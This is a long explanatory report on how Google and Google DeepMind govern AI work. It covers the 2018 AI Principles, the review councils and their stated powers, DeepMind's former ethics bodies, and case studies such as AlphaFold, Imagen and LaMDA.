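# Responsibility and safety governance at Google and Google DeepMind

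## Which bodies oversee AI at Google, and what can each decide?

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models. Since 2017, the company and the laboratory have set up more than a dozen internal teams, committees and councils to judge whether AI work is safe and ethical enough to go ahead. Some can only give advice, but a few can, at least on paper, hold a product back.

Outsiders learn about these bodies from Google's own reports and posts, and from news stories that rely on unnamed employees. The two can describe the same event quite differently. When Google reorganised its AI research in April 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Jeff Dean would take on an "elevated role" as chief scientist. Fortune (2023) reported, from two people familiar with the matter, that Dean was moving out of management. Both accounts may well be true, since a chief scientist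 need not manage anyone, but Pichai's alone would mislead a reader about who was in charge.

### How the company fits together

Alphabet is the parent company and Google its main subsidiary. Pichai runs both. Until 2023 the group had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain was a team inside Google Research, the company's general research division. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014 and that later sat directly under Alphabet, with its co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. In April 2023 Pichai merged the two into Google DeepMind and made Hassabis its chief executive. In a message titled *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

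Google Research continued after the merger under a different executive, James Manyika. It kept algorithms, quantum computing, health and responsible AI, the last of which was an odd choice given the merger's stated purpose. As a result, for about a year, many of the people who studied the harms of large models worked in a different division from those who built Google's largest models. In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Research would join Google DeepMind.

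Google DeepMind's leadership changed again on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up daily management to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai. He is responsible for developing the Gemini models and for the Gemini app, one of the main products built on them.

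Google's global affairs division, which builds no AI, handles lobbying and public policy and has also housed compliance staff. The central team that checked AI projects against Google's ethical rules was part of this division before Google broke the team up in early 2024, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news story that drew on four people familiar with the changes. In September 2026, global affairs also took in a Google DeepMind team of about 90 people who tested models for risks. DIGITIMES covered the move shortly beforehand in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

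### The AI Principles of 2018

Most of these bodies measure projects against the AI Principles, which Pichai published on 7 June 2018. They followed employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon project for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Employees petitioned Pichai in April 2018 to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). The petition gathered more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, and Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract.

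It is less clear how much the protest shaped the Principles. Kelleher describes them as something Google issued under pressure. According to Google's own account in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company began work on an ethical charter in 2017, before the petition, and Pichai did not mention Maven in his announcement. But he spent a paragraph on weapons and military contracts, which would be strange if the protest had played no part. Probably Google already had a draft, and the protest determined when the Principles came out and how much they said about weapons.

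The announcement, as Google published it, sets seven objectives. AI should:

1. be socially beneficial, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, above all on sensitive characteristics such as race, gender or income;
3. be built and tested for safety;
4. be accountable to people, with chances for feedback and appeal and with human control;
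5. incorporate privacy by design;
6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence;
7. be available for uses that fit these principles, which Google would judge by a technology's main purpose, how unique it is, the scale of its use and how closely Google is involved.

Pichai then named four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy: technology likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. He added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google dropped the four exclusions when it rewrote the Principles in February 2025.

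These rules are less firm than they look, and someone has to interpret them for each project. The first exclusion allows Google to proceed with a technology that carries a material risk of harm if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The weapons exclusion depends on what counts as a "principal purpose". The surveillance exclusion depends on an agreed international norm, but Google conceded in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that countries often disagree about what surveillance is. In December 2018, Google explained that it had kept the Principles "intentionally high-level" for flexibility and had built a formal review structure to interpret them. Launch decisions therefore depend more on whoever interprets the Principles than on their text.

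### Three different powers

Saying that a committee "oversees" AI can mean any of three things, depending on what happens when the committee objects.

A body *advises* when project leaders hear its opinion but don't have to follow it. It *sets conditions* when a project can go ahead only after some change, such as filtering what a model produces, limiting who may use it, or publishing an account of its weaknesses. It *approves or refuses* when nothing can launch without its consent.

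Google's own documents differ on whether its AI Principles reviewers advise, set conditions or refuse projects. These reviewers assess internally whether a research project, dataset or product complies with the Principles. Google's 2022 update called what they provide "launch guidance", which sounds like advice, but the possible results were approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. Most projects were approved on the understanding that the team would apply the reviewers' suggestions, which made those suggestions conditions for launch. The undated one-page summary *The AI Principles Review Process* gives reviewers a larger role, saying that they decide whether Google should pursue an application at all.

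Google DeepMind describes its councils' powers in milder and more consistent terms. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. The page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. A second group, the AGI Safety Council (ASC), looks at extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of task. It makes "recommendations on safety measures" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Neither phrase includes a right of veto. The councils may still have one in practice, since a recommendation from a co-founder of the laboratory may be hard to ignore, but in these descriptions the company commits itself only to advice, partnership and recommendations.

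### Launching a model and launching an application

Who reviews a launch also depends on whether it is a model or an application. A *model* is a trained system, such as Gemini 3. An *application* is a product or feature that uses a model, such as the AI answers in Search, the Gemini app, or the Chrome agent that carries out tasks on websites. By early 2025, Google (2025) had described requirements for models and for applications. Its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February 2026, assigned the two to different reviewers. Model launches go to the Launch Review forum, a meeting at Google DeepMind. Application launches, of which there are far more, go through Google's general launch system, central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application.

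The division makes sense because models and products raise different problems. Some dangers come with a model wherever it is used, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's published protocol for these dangers, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk without mitigation. Other dangers appear only once a product gives the model something to act on. The Chrome agent could spend a user's money, so Google made it ask for confirmation before payments, purchases and social media posts. Testing the underlying model could not have shown whether that safeguard was needed or sufficient.

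Blocking a model also has wider consequences than blocking an application. A body that blocks a model keeps it out of every product, but one that blocks a feature in Search leaves the same model available to the Gemini app and outside developers. In its 2026 report, Google says that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", but says only that experts review applications. It adds that reviews before a launch determine whether a model or product needs additional protections, which amounts to a power to set conditions. Google does not say there whether anyone involved in the review of applications can refuse one outright.

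The AGI Futures Council, a group of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, sits above both kinds of review. It considers the long-term development of AGI, not individual launches. It offers the board and management "perspectives and recommendations", so its role is also advisory.

### The bodies and their stated powers

The table's information on the older bodies comes mainly from Google's accounts of 2018 to 2022. In the 2021 update, Google described a central review team, separate committees for the cloud and health businesses, and an executive council above them for the hardest cases. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) identifies the heads of two current teams. The description of the AI responsibility team, which moved in September 2026, comes from Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. That article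 relays a Wall Street Journal story based on an internal email and message board discussions.

"Undisclosed" means that Google has not published the detail. The last column lists each body's powers as these accounts describe them, which may not match what happened in practice. The table omits privacy and diversity councils, whose work goes well beyond AI.

| Body | Dates | Place in the company | Head | Stated power |
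|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society unit | Began October 2017 | DeepMind | Verity Harding and Sean Legassick | Research on the social effects of AI |
| Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) | 2018 to January 2024 | Central Google; in the Office of Compliance and Integrity from 2022 | Jen Gennai | Approve, set conditions or refuse; passes cases that affect several products to the ATRC |
| Group of senior experts | Began 2018 | Across Alphabet | Undisclosed | Advise |
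| Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) | Began 2018; end undisclosed | Senior product, research and business executives, in rotation | Undisclosed | Approve or refuse; set policy for several product areas |
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) | 26 March to 4 April 2019 | Experts from outside Google | Kent Walker of global affairs announced it | Advise |
| Cloud AI product review committee | Active by 2019 | Google Cloud | Undisclosed | Set conditions; approve or refuse |
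| Cloud AI deal review committee | Active by 2020 | Google Cloud | Four senior executives, names undisclosed | Approve or refuse custom projects for customers; all four must agree |
| Health Ethics Committee | Began 2020 | Google's health work | Undisclosed | Guidance and decisions on ethical issues |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Active by April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Evaluate and advise |
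| AGI Safety Council (ASC) | Active by April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Advise |
| Trust and Safety | Took over most of RESIN in 2024 | Central Google | Laurie Richardson (February 2026) | Testing; power over launches undisclosed |
| AI responsibility team | In Google DeepMind until September 2026 | Now in global affairs | Helen King was vice president for responsibility in February 2026 | Testing and research; power over launches undisclosed |
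| Launch Review forum | Active by February 2026 | Google DeepMind | Undisclosed | Approve model releases |
| Application launch reviews | Active by February 2026 | Across Google | Undisclosed | Set conditions; power to refuse undisclosed |
| AGI Futures Council | Active by February 2026 | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Undisclosed | Advise |

Of the bodies in the 2026 report and on Google DeepMind's own page, only the two safety councils have publicly named heads, and both councils are advisory. The forum that approves models has no publicly named chair or members. When Google first described its review structure in December 2018, 9to5Google noted that the company also had not publicly named the leaders or members of any of its three groups, including the council of executives that made the most difficult decisions.

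## What did DeepMind's own ethics bodies do before the 2023 merger?

Until Google merged its AI laboratories in April 2023, DeepMind had its own ethics bodies and written principles. A research unit called Ethics and Society studied AI's effects on the world, and a committee reviewed DeepMind's own projects. The committee had more influence on what DeepMind released, though the unit got most of the press coverage. The least known of the three bodies was the ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014, whose membership was still secret in 2017.

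### The Ethics and Society unit

*Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, published by Sean Legassick and Verity Harding on 3 October 2017, announced the unit that the two would lead. Harding had led public policy for Google's European business and Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The unit was meant to help people who build AI apply ethics in their work, and to help the public foresee what AI might do and influence its course. It would do its own research, fund research elsewhere, and take advice from a group of outside Fellows.

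The announcement gave no staff numbers, but *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) reported that the unit had eight full-time employees and planned to have about 25 within a year, with its first research due in early 2018. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* added that the unit had nine partner institutions and would publish all its research openly. Its research themes included bias in algorithms, accountability, the economic effects of automation, autonomous weapons, and how to build AI systems that share human values.

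DeepMind also published five principles for the unit's research, listed in Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017). The research should benefit society, rest on evidence, be transparent, draw on several disciplines, and include a wide range of people. The transparency principle also covered funding arrangements, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017).

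The six Fellows were unpaid. DeepMind's review of the year, *2017* (2017), named five of them: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and James Manyika, who then chaired the McKinsey Global Institute. Gizmodo Australia's report of the launch included the sixth, Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. DeepMind said that the Fellows would "help provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on the unit's research strategy and programme of work, rather than on the company as a whole. Manyika later joined Google and led Google Research after the merger.

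### Research and events that DeepMind funded

Much of the unit's early work was funding other people's projects or bringing people together. The clearest example is the Forum for Ethical AI, run by the RSA, a British charity that promotes public debate. The forum planned a citizens' jury, in which members of the public would hear from experts and then discuss when organisations should let AI make decisions about people. *Artificial Intelligence*, the forum's first report, by Balaram, Greenham and Leonard, thanks "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme" for its support.

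The report included a YouGov survey of the UK population, in which only 32% of respondents knew that organisations used AI to make decisions and 9% knew of automated decision systems in criminal justice. About 60% opposed using such systems in criminal justice or the workplace. Balaram and colleagues proposed that AI should count as ethical only if its design and use followed values that the public had worked out in discussion with experts. That is a demanding definition for a company to sponsor, since it would take the final word on ethics away from the company's own staff, but the RSA had no means of holding DeepMind to it.

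A second programme was a series of public lectures on AI and its consequences. The Royal Society (2017) announced it with DeepMind on 4 October, a day after the unit's launch. The unit's first months also included a Wired Live conference session on biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the British armed forces.

DeepMind also funded an academic project at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University, on how to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. According to Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, the project began in January 2018 under Sandra Wachter, a specialist in law and AI. Williams does not say whether the money came through the Ethics and Society unit, though the unit existed to fund this sort of research.

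This grant raised concerns about transparency. Williams found two papers on algorithmic accountability by Wachter and her colleague Brent Mittelstadt, both published after the project began, that did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. Other academics told Williams that disclosure would be normal. The institute replied that the two researchers' more recent papers acknowledged the funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. So the funding doesn't seem to have led to conclusions that favoured the industry. Researchers also decide what to disclose in their own papers, so the omission was not exactly a breach of DeepMind's own promise. But a reader of those two papers would not have known that an AI company was funding this research on AI accountability.

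### Was the unit a response to bad publicity?

DeepMind launched the unit three months after the UK's data regulator ruled against a deal that gave the company the records of 1.6 million hospital patients, and critics noticed the timing. SiliconANGLE linked the two events in its headline, and Silicon Republic reported that many people had criticised DeepMind for it. Quartz wrote that large technology companies had spent a year making a show of their commitment to ethics "while producing little of value".

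Critics also questioned the unit's independence. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch asked how a company could fund impartial research into the ethics of a technology from which it hoped to profit. In *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, a post written within days of the launch, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics expected the unit to be an important source of knowledge, but thought it would lack the independence needed to win public confidence because it sat inside DeepMind.

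DeepMind did not accept that the unit was a reaction to anything. Legassick and Harding did not mention patient data and justified the unit on the general grounds that technology "is not value neutral", so the people who make it must take responsibility for its effects. DeepMind had addressed the hospital case separately in July, in Suleyman and King's (2017) *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. On independence, the company pointed to the Fellows and to the research principles it had developed with them and with other academics and civil society groups. When Williams asked about the Oxford funding in 2019, DeepMind said it was proud to have supported the university through "unrestricted donations". This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's website, which, according to Williams, said the money would support a particular research project.

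The timing alone is inconclusive. DeepMind had probably begun planning the unit before the ruling, since three months is not long to recruit eight employees, six Fellows and nine partners. But it could still have been responding to the press, which had been criticising the hospital deal since 2016. A better argument for the critics is that the unit would not have caught the problem, because the hospital deal went wrong through a decision inside DeepMind and the unit's job was to study AI in society.

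### The unit's influence on DeepMind's own work

At its launch, the unit had no say over products. *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the staff who built products but would not help build them. Quartz likewise saw "no indication" that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

Later, people working under the same name did get involved in projects. DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, an undated job advertisement, describes an Ethics and Society team that worked "across all areas of the organisation" on the benefits and risks of projects. The successful applicant would interview experts, analyse the ethics of work in the life sciences, help put safeguards in place, and give researchers "evidence-based recommendations". This was a real but advisory role in DeepMind's research. The advertisement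 does not indicate that the bioethicist or the team could hold up a project whose leaders disagreed.

### What became of the unit

DeepMind does not appear to have announced the unit's end. The unit's web page was still up in August 2019, when the Internet Archive saved a copy. DeepMind's *AI for everyone*, a page of further reading for its podcast, also listed the unit at some point before October 2020. The bioethicist advertisement may be later than either, but it calls the employer DeepMind, not Google DeepMind, which suggests a date before the merger. An outside directory, Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), now marks the unit as "put to rest", but gives no date or reason and gets the founding year wrong.

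The Ethics and Society staff seem to have continued their work under other team names. Harding later went to Cambridge on secondment. *Verity Harding*, an undated profile from Jesus College, Cambridge, lists her as global head of DeepMind's Policy and Partnerships team and describes the team as a research and engagement unit that she founded "to explore the real-world impacts of artificial intelligence". She and Legassick had launched Ethics and Society in nearly the same words, so the team was probably the same unit, or the part of it that dealt with outsiders, under a new name. It is unclear when Legassick left.

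By 2022 DeepMind had a separate team for ethics research. Its *Ethics Research Intern* advertised a place on an Ethics Research Team starting that May. The team's scientists published academic work on AI ethics, wrote case studies for internal use and supported DeepMind's "training and review processes", according to *Ethics Research Scientist*, another undated advertisement. By 2025 a team called Responsible Development and Innovation had the job of advising projects. Google DeepMind's *Operational Ethics & Safety Manager* describes the team as partnering with research teams to consider the "downstream impacts" of what they make, which is much how the bioethicist's work was described. DeepMind seems to have gradually divided the unit's work among policy, research and project advice, but this is an inference from job advertisements and biographies. The company has not published a history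 of these teams.

### The Institutional Review Committee

DeepMind reviewed its own work through the Institutional Review Committee (IRC). The fullest account of the committee is *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), by five DeepMind employees. The committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy staff.

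Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not say who chaired the committee. The most likely candidate is one of the five, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. The World Economic Forum's biography, *Lila Ibrahim*, says she was in charge of governance and ethics and chaired the company's "cross-functional responsibility" initiatives, but it does not mention the committee.

Alongside the committee, DeepMind had a set of Operating Principles, which committed it to social benefit, scientific excellence, safety and ethics, accountability to people, responsible sharing of knowledge, and diversity. The principles also ruled out four kinds of work, which closely match the four exclusions in Google's 2018 AI Principles, although DeepMind traced its own principles back to its founding.

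The committee's name recalls the institutional review boards that must approve medical research on people and can refuse it. DeepMind described its committee's powers less firmly. Members would "suggest areas of research and applications to change or slow", find ways to widen a technology's benefits, and point out projects that needed more outside consultation. These powers are advisory, but in the same account DeepMind described the committee endorsing releases, which suggests that at least some projects needed its agreement. DeepMind did not say what happened when the committee withheld its endorsement, and gave no example of a project that the committee had slowed.

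### How DeepMind decided to release AlphaFold

DeepMind described only one case in detail, AlphaFold, its system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020, as the company prepared to enter AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years for such predictions, staff realised that it might do very well and began to ask how it could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. DeepMind lacked expertise in many of these areas, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

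The most serious worry was that someone might use AlphaFold to cause harm, by accident or on purpose. DeepMind was cautious at first, but after the consultations it concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. It also concluded that future systems would need a fresh assessment. Many of the specialists also argued strongly that free and widespread access would do the most good.

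The consultation clearly changed one decision. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. The outside experts persuaded the company to publish them with a confidence measure for each part of a structure, so that biologists could judge when to rely on a prediction and when to use another method. A low score also turned out to be a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape to predict, according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023).

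The experts also warned that the benefits might go mainly to fields that were already well funded. DeepMind responded by partnering with groups in underfunded areas, including one that develops drugs for neglected diseases such as Chagas disease.

The IRC then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code and opened a free database with EMBL-EBI, a public bioinformatics institute. The database labels the high-confidence and low-confidence parts of each protein structure. It first covered every protein in the human body and grew to more than 200 million structures by September 2022. At that point, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse.

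This process was careful and improved the release. It provides little evidence about whether the committee could have stopped a release, because the specialists' advice favoured openness and the company was keen to share its results. The documented change also came from outsiders, and the published account does not separate the committee's questions from those of the AlphaFold team. DeepMind called AlphaFold more complex than most of its research projects, so an ordinary paper probably got a much quicker review.

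The committee seems to have continued after the merger. In June 2023, two months later, Ibrahim told TNW about an internal review committee with the same mix of members. Ibrahim co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind now calls its "longstanding internal review group", so the council is probably the IRC under a new name.

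## How did Google review projects against its AI Principles?

DeepMind had its own committee, but other parts of Google could take an AI project to the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN). RESIN handled routine cases, and a council of senior executives handled those that could affect several products. Almost all the evidence on these reviews comes from Google and its managers, who chose which cases to describe, so the cases probably show the system at its best.

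### The three tiers

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, announced the structure in December 2018, according to VentureBeat. RESIN assessed each project first. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, user researchers and lawyers, some of them part-time. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet contributed knowledge of particular technologies and uses. The executive council, which Google later called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), decided the hardest cases.

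It is unclear how much authority the senior experts had. In 2018, Google wrote only that they provided expertise, but according to its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), they also had "authority to make product or technology launch decisions". Google did not explain the difference. Perhaps the group itself only advised, but its members were senior managers who could already approve or stop launches in their own divisions.

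Google had reorganized the tiers by 2021. Its update that year described a first tier made up of the product teams' own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second tier consisted of RESIN and separate committees for particular businesses, and the third was the ATRC. The senior experts no longer had a tier of their own. The first formal reviewers of a product were therefore members of the team building it, who knew it best but also had the most reason to want it launched.

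### The Advanced Technology Review Council

The ATRC consisted of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2021). Google has not named the ATRC's chair or members, or published its term lengths, voting rules or number of cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether executives judged products from businesses they ran.

Google and its managers have described five of the council's decisions:

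- In 2018 it backed a proposal by Google Cloud's reviewers not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, an interface that would have let outside developers build the technology into their own software.
- It later approved a much narrower product, the Celebrity Recognition API, which helps media companies find famous people in their film and video libraries.
- By 2020 it had decided that Google would not release text-to-speech models as open source, because people could misuse them.
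- In 2020 it held back new services that infer emotions, partly because people in different cultures read the same facial expression differently.
- In 2021 it allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously", but ruled that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review.

Most of these decisions set a policy for a whole technology and left individual products to other reviewers. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the council also conducted the final review of any case that reached it, and could order significant changes to a project or stop it.

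### How a case reached the reviewers

Any employee could ask for a review of a new product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Requests came in mainly through an internal website, where RESIN also kept guidance and past cases. The team also looked through upcoming research and customer deals for projects with unusually high risks, which would then need a formal review.

Google intended formal reviews for projects in sensitive fields, or where the ethical problems or their remedies were unclear. Teams with simpler questions could go to RESIN's office hours. Most AI projects in the early years therefore probably launched without a formal review. By contrast, Google's Privacy Advisory Council reviewed every project for privacy problems.

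The ATRC's 2021 ruling made review compulsory for language models. By 2023 the requirement was much broader. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) said that the company reviewed all generative AI projects, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, and paid particular attention to areas such as government, health, finance, education, employment and biometrics. This wider coverage mattered because reviewers could not stop a project that never came up for review.

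### Comparing a project with earlier cases

Reviewers first identified which principles a project might breach, then looked for precedents. Google's one-page summary describes this process as similar to case law. RESIN kept a library of past decisions and revisited them as new solutions appeared. Employees on a six-month ethics fellowship added fictional cases about possible future problems, such as deepfakes.

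The reviewers also used outside references, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's index of corruption. The last two rate countries, so reviewers presumably considered where a customer would use a system as well as what the system did.

Google's reviews of text-to-speech research show how one case could influence later ones. A research group wrote a paper about a system that could adapt to new uses with much less data than usual. The system might help people who had lost their voices to illness, but someone might also use it to imitate a particular person or fool a voice-operated security system. The reviewers considered whether publishing the paper would do more harm than good, and whether the system could copy voices of some ages or accents more easily than others.

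They approved the paper because the system needed better recordings than an attacker could take from the internet, and because listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. But Google decided not to release the code or the models. Several other text-to-speech projects then went up to the executive council, which made this restriction a company-wide policy. The policy later shaped Google Cloud's speech service and Google Lens, the company's visual search tool.

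Precedents were less useful for surveillance, because countries define it differently. In 2022 RESIN was testing a separate framework for these cases. The reviewer first looked at what a system was for, since a home camera raises different problems from mass monitoring of public places. The reviewer then considered whether the user would be a government, another public body, a company or an individual, and finally looked at safeguards, such as compulsory face blurring or contract terms that ruled out certain uses. An acceptable system had to satisfy at least four tests from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality.

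The team used this framework on Dynamic World, a dataset that uses satellite images to track land use in near real time. The reviewers concluded that its benefits to environmental research outweighed the potential for harm.

### Consulting experts

Reviewers could consult Google's specialists in privacy, security or fairness. The team also consulted employee groups for people underrepresented in the technology industry and, for some projects, outside organisations. The Dynamic World reviewers worked with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights.

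BSR's advice had a large effect on the Celebrity Recognition API. Google commissioned BSR to assess the API's effects on human rights, and BSR warned that customers could use the API for surveillance. The product team followed BSR's recommendations by defining "celebrity" narrowly, limiting access to customers that Google had vetted, and letting celebrities opt out. Customers could not add names to the list of celebrities, even for private use. Google chose the adviser, but the restrictions were specific enough to make misuse considerably harder.

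### Rating the risk

In its first reviews, in 2018, Google considered the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. RESIN adopted a more formal risk assessment framework in 2022. In that year's update, Google defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers looked at *inherent risk*, meaning the risk before safeguards, and matched each risk to measures that could reduce it. They also considered the harm of not launching, since a new product might solve a problem that would otherwise continue.

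Google's example of that last point was AI that helps doctors diagnose disease. Suppose the company wants to launch a tool that checks photographs of skin for cancer. All the numbers are invented. The tool would be used by 100,000 patients a year and would miss a cancer in 1 patient in 1,000, while doctors working without it would miss one in 3 patients in 1,000. Each missed cancer counts as 10 points of harm.

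- Risk of launching: 10 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 1,000 points a year
- Harm of not launching: 10 × 0.003 × 100,000 = 3,000 points a year

On these totals, Google should launch the tool. But suppose that 10,000 of the patients have dark skin, and that the tool misses a cancer in 5 of every 1,000 of them. That makes 50 missed cancers, or 500 points, compared with 30, or 300 points, for doctors alone. The launch would help patients overall but leave those with dark skin worse off, which would conflict with the principle against unfair bias.

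A reviewer could respond by requiring that a doctor also examine every patient with dark skin. If this halved the tool's misses in that group, they would fall to 25, fewer than doctors would miss alone. The concern is realistic, since Google said in 2021 that it still had to do more work to understand how DermAssist, its actual tool for skin conditions, performed on the darkest and lightest skin.

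Google's explanation of the rule gives no scale for magnitude and no score above which reviewers should refuse a project. Researchers can run a medical trial to measure how often a diagnostic tool fails, but nobody can measure in advance how often people will use an image generator to humiliate someone, so in such cases the likelihood is mostly a judgement.

### Approval, conditions and refusal

According to Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or "non-approval". A team that failed a review could change its project and try again, so "non-approval" may often have meant the same as "rework" in that year's annual update.

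Reviewers and project teams usually worked out changes together over several rounds. Senior managers then approved the changes, which became part of the product's development plan. The most common condition was that the team publish documentation, either a *model card*, which describes how a model performs and where it falls short, or a *data card*, which explains where a dataset came from. The number of reviews that led to one of these cards rose by 68% in a year, according to the post.

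Another frequent condition was testing by ProFair, a group within RESIN that looked for bias and other weaknesses in products. Its consultations doubled in 2022.

Some conditions limited what a team could release. In 2020 a Google researcher asked for a review of a paper, written with the University of California, Berkeley, on five ways to fool software that detects deepfakes. The paper could help both people who build detectors and people who want to evade them. The reviewers let the researchers publish the findings but not release the model they had used. The researchers presented the paper at an academic workshop.

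When a case was escalated to the ATRC, the council's decision could also be added to the library of precedents. Google has not published how many projects the reviewers refused.

### The review of Imagen and Parti

Google's fullest account of a review concerns Imagen and Parti, two models that generate pictures from written descriptions. The reviewers saw early on that a model free to produce images of people would also produce deepfakes, pornography, violent scenes and demeaning stereotypes. Google therefore blocked all images of people, even for employees testing the models.

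The testers were disappointed, especially since other companies' models could already generate people. The researchers looked for a safer way to allow at least some images of people. They generated 20,000 pictures of human faces and ran them through existing face-detection software to see whether it could pick out the photorealistic ones. The software worked well even on generated images, so Google relaxed the ban and let testers produce pictures of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared.

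This reduced the risk of someone mistaking a generated image for a photograph of a real person, but it did not address stereotypes. Imagen's text-processing component had been trained on a huge, mostly unfiltered collection of web material and had picked up some of its biases. In small internal tests, Google found that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to show occupations according to Western gender stereotypes. It also found bias in how Imagen showed activities, events and objects, even in images without people.

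Imagen also had a quality problem with pictures of people. In comparisons with other models, raters preferred Imagen's pictures much more often when they did not contain people. Google added filters for requests that broke its rules and asked specialists to try to get unacceptable output from the models. It concluded that these measures had reduced the risk but not removed it, and decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

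In its case study, Google credits the reviewers with recognising the danger of images of people, but does not say whether RESIN, the research team or the ATRC decided against the release. It also reports no separate decision on Parti. The case is good evidence that the process could change a project, since employees worked under the ban and the researchers had to do an experiment to loosen it. It is weaker evidence of a veto, because the research team may have agreed that Imagen was not ready.

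Google's position changed within about a year. In 2023 the company again discussed photorealistic images of people, this time weighing the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators. It decided to make the technology available with strict testing, filters and other limits. Google seems to have given more weight in this decision to the harm of not launching, which reviewers were meant to consider under the 2022 framework.

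### LaMDA's eleven reviews

By late 2022, Google had reviewed LaMDA, its language model for conversation, eleven times under its AI Principles. The main concerns were unfair answers, false statements, and people's tendency to treat the model as if it were human. Google let members of the public try LaMDA in the AI Test Kitchen, a website for experimental products, which also needed several reviews.

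Google did not explain what each of LaMDA's eleven reviews covered. The number of reviews shows that one approval did not clear a model for every later use. It does not mean that LaMDA failed ten times, because the reviews may have dealt with different uses and versions of the model.

### Separate committees in Cloud, Health and hardware

Some of Google's businesses had problems that a central team would struggle to judge, so they set up their own reviews. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had two committees. Iced Tea reviewed general products that many customers might use, and Lemonaid reviewed systems that a single customer had asked Google to build. Andrew Moore, who led Cloud's AI work, thought the names were acronyms whose meanings everyone had forgotten, according to *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022).

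The committees asked different questions because Iced Tea had to consider everyone who might buy a product, while Lemonaid could look at one customer and one purpose. For example, Cloud considered software that would check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. A manager could use the same software to block a union, and a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents. Moore told Kahn about a single-customer case, in which a company wanted to judge how stressed its callers were from their breathing and tone of voice. Google stayed away from that project because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias.

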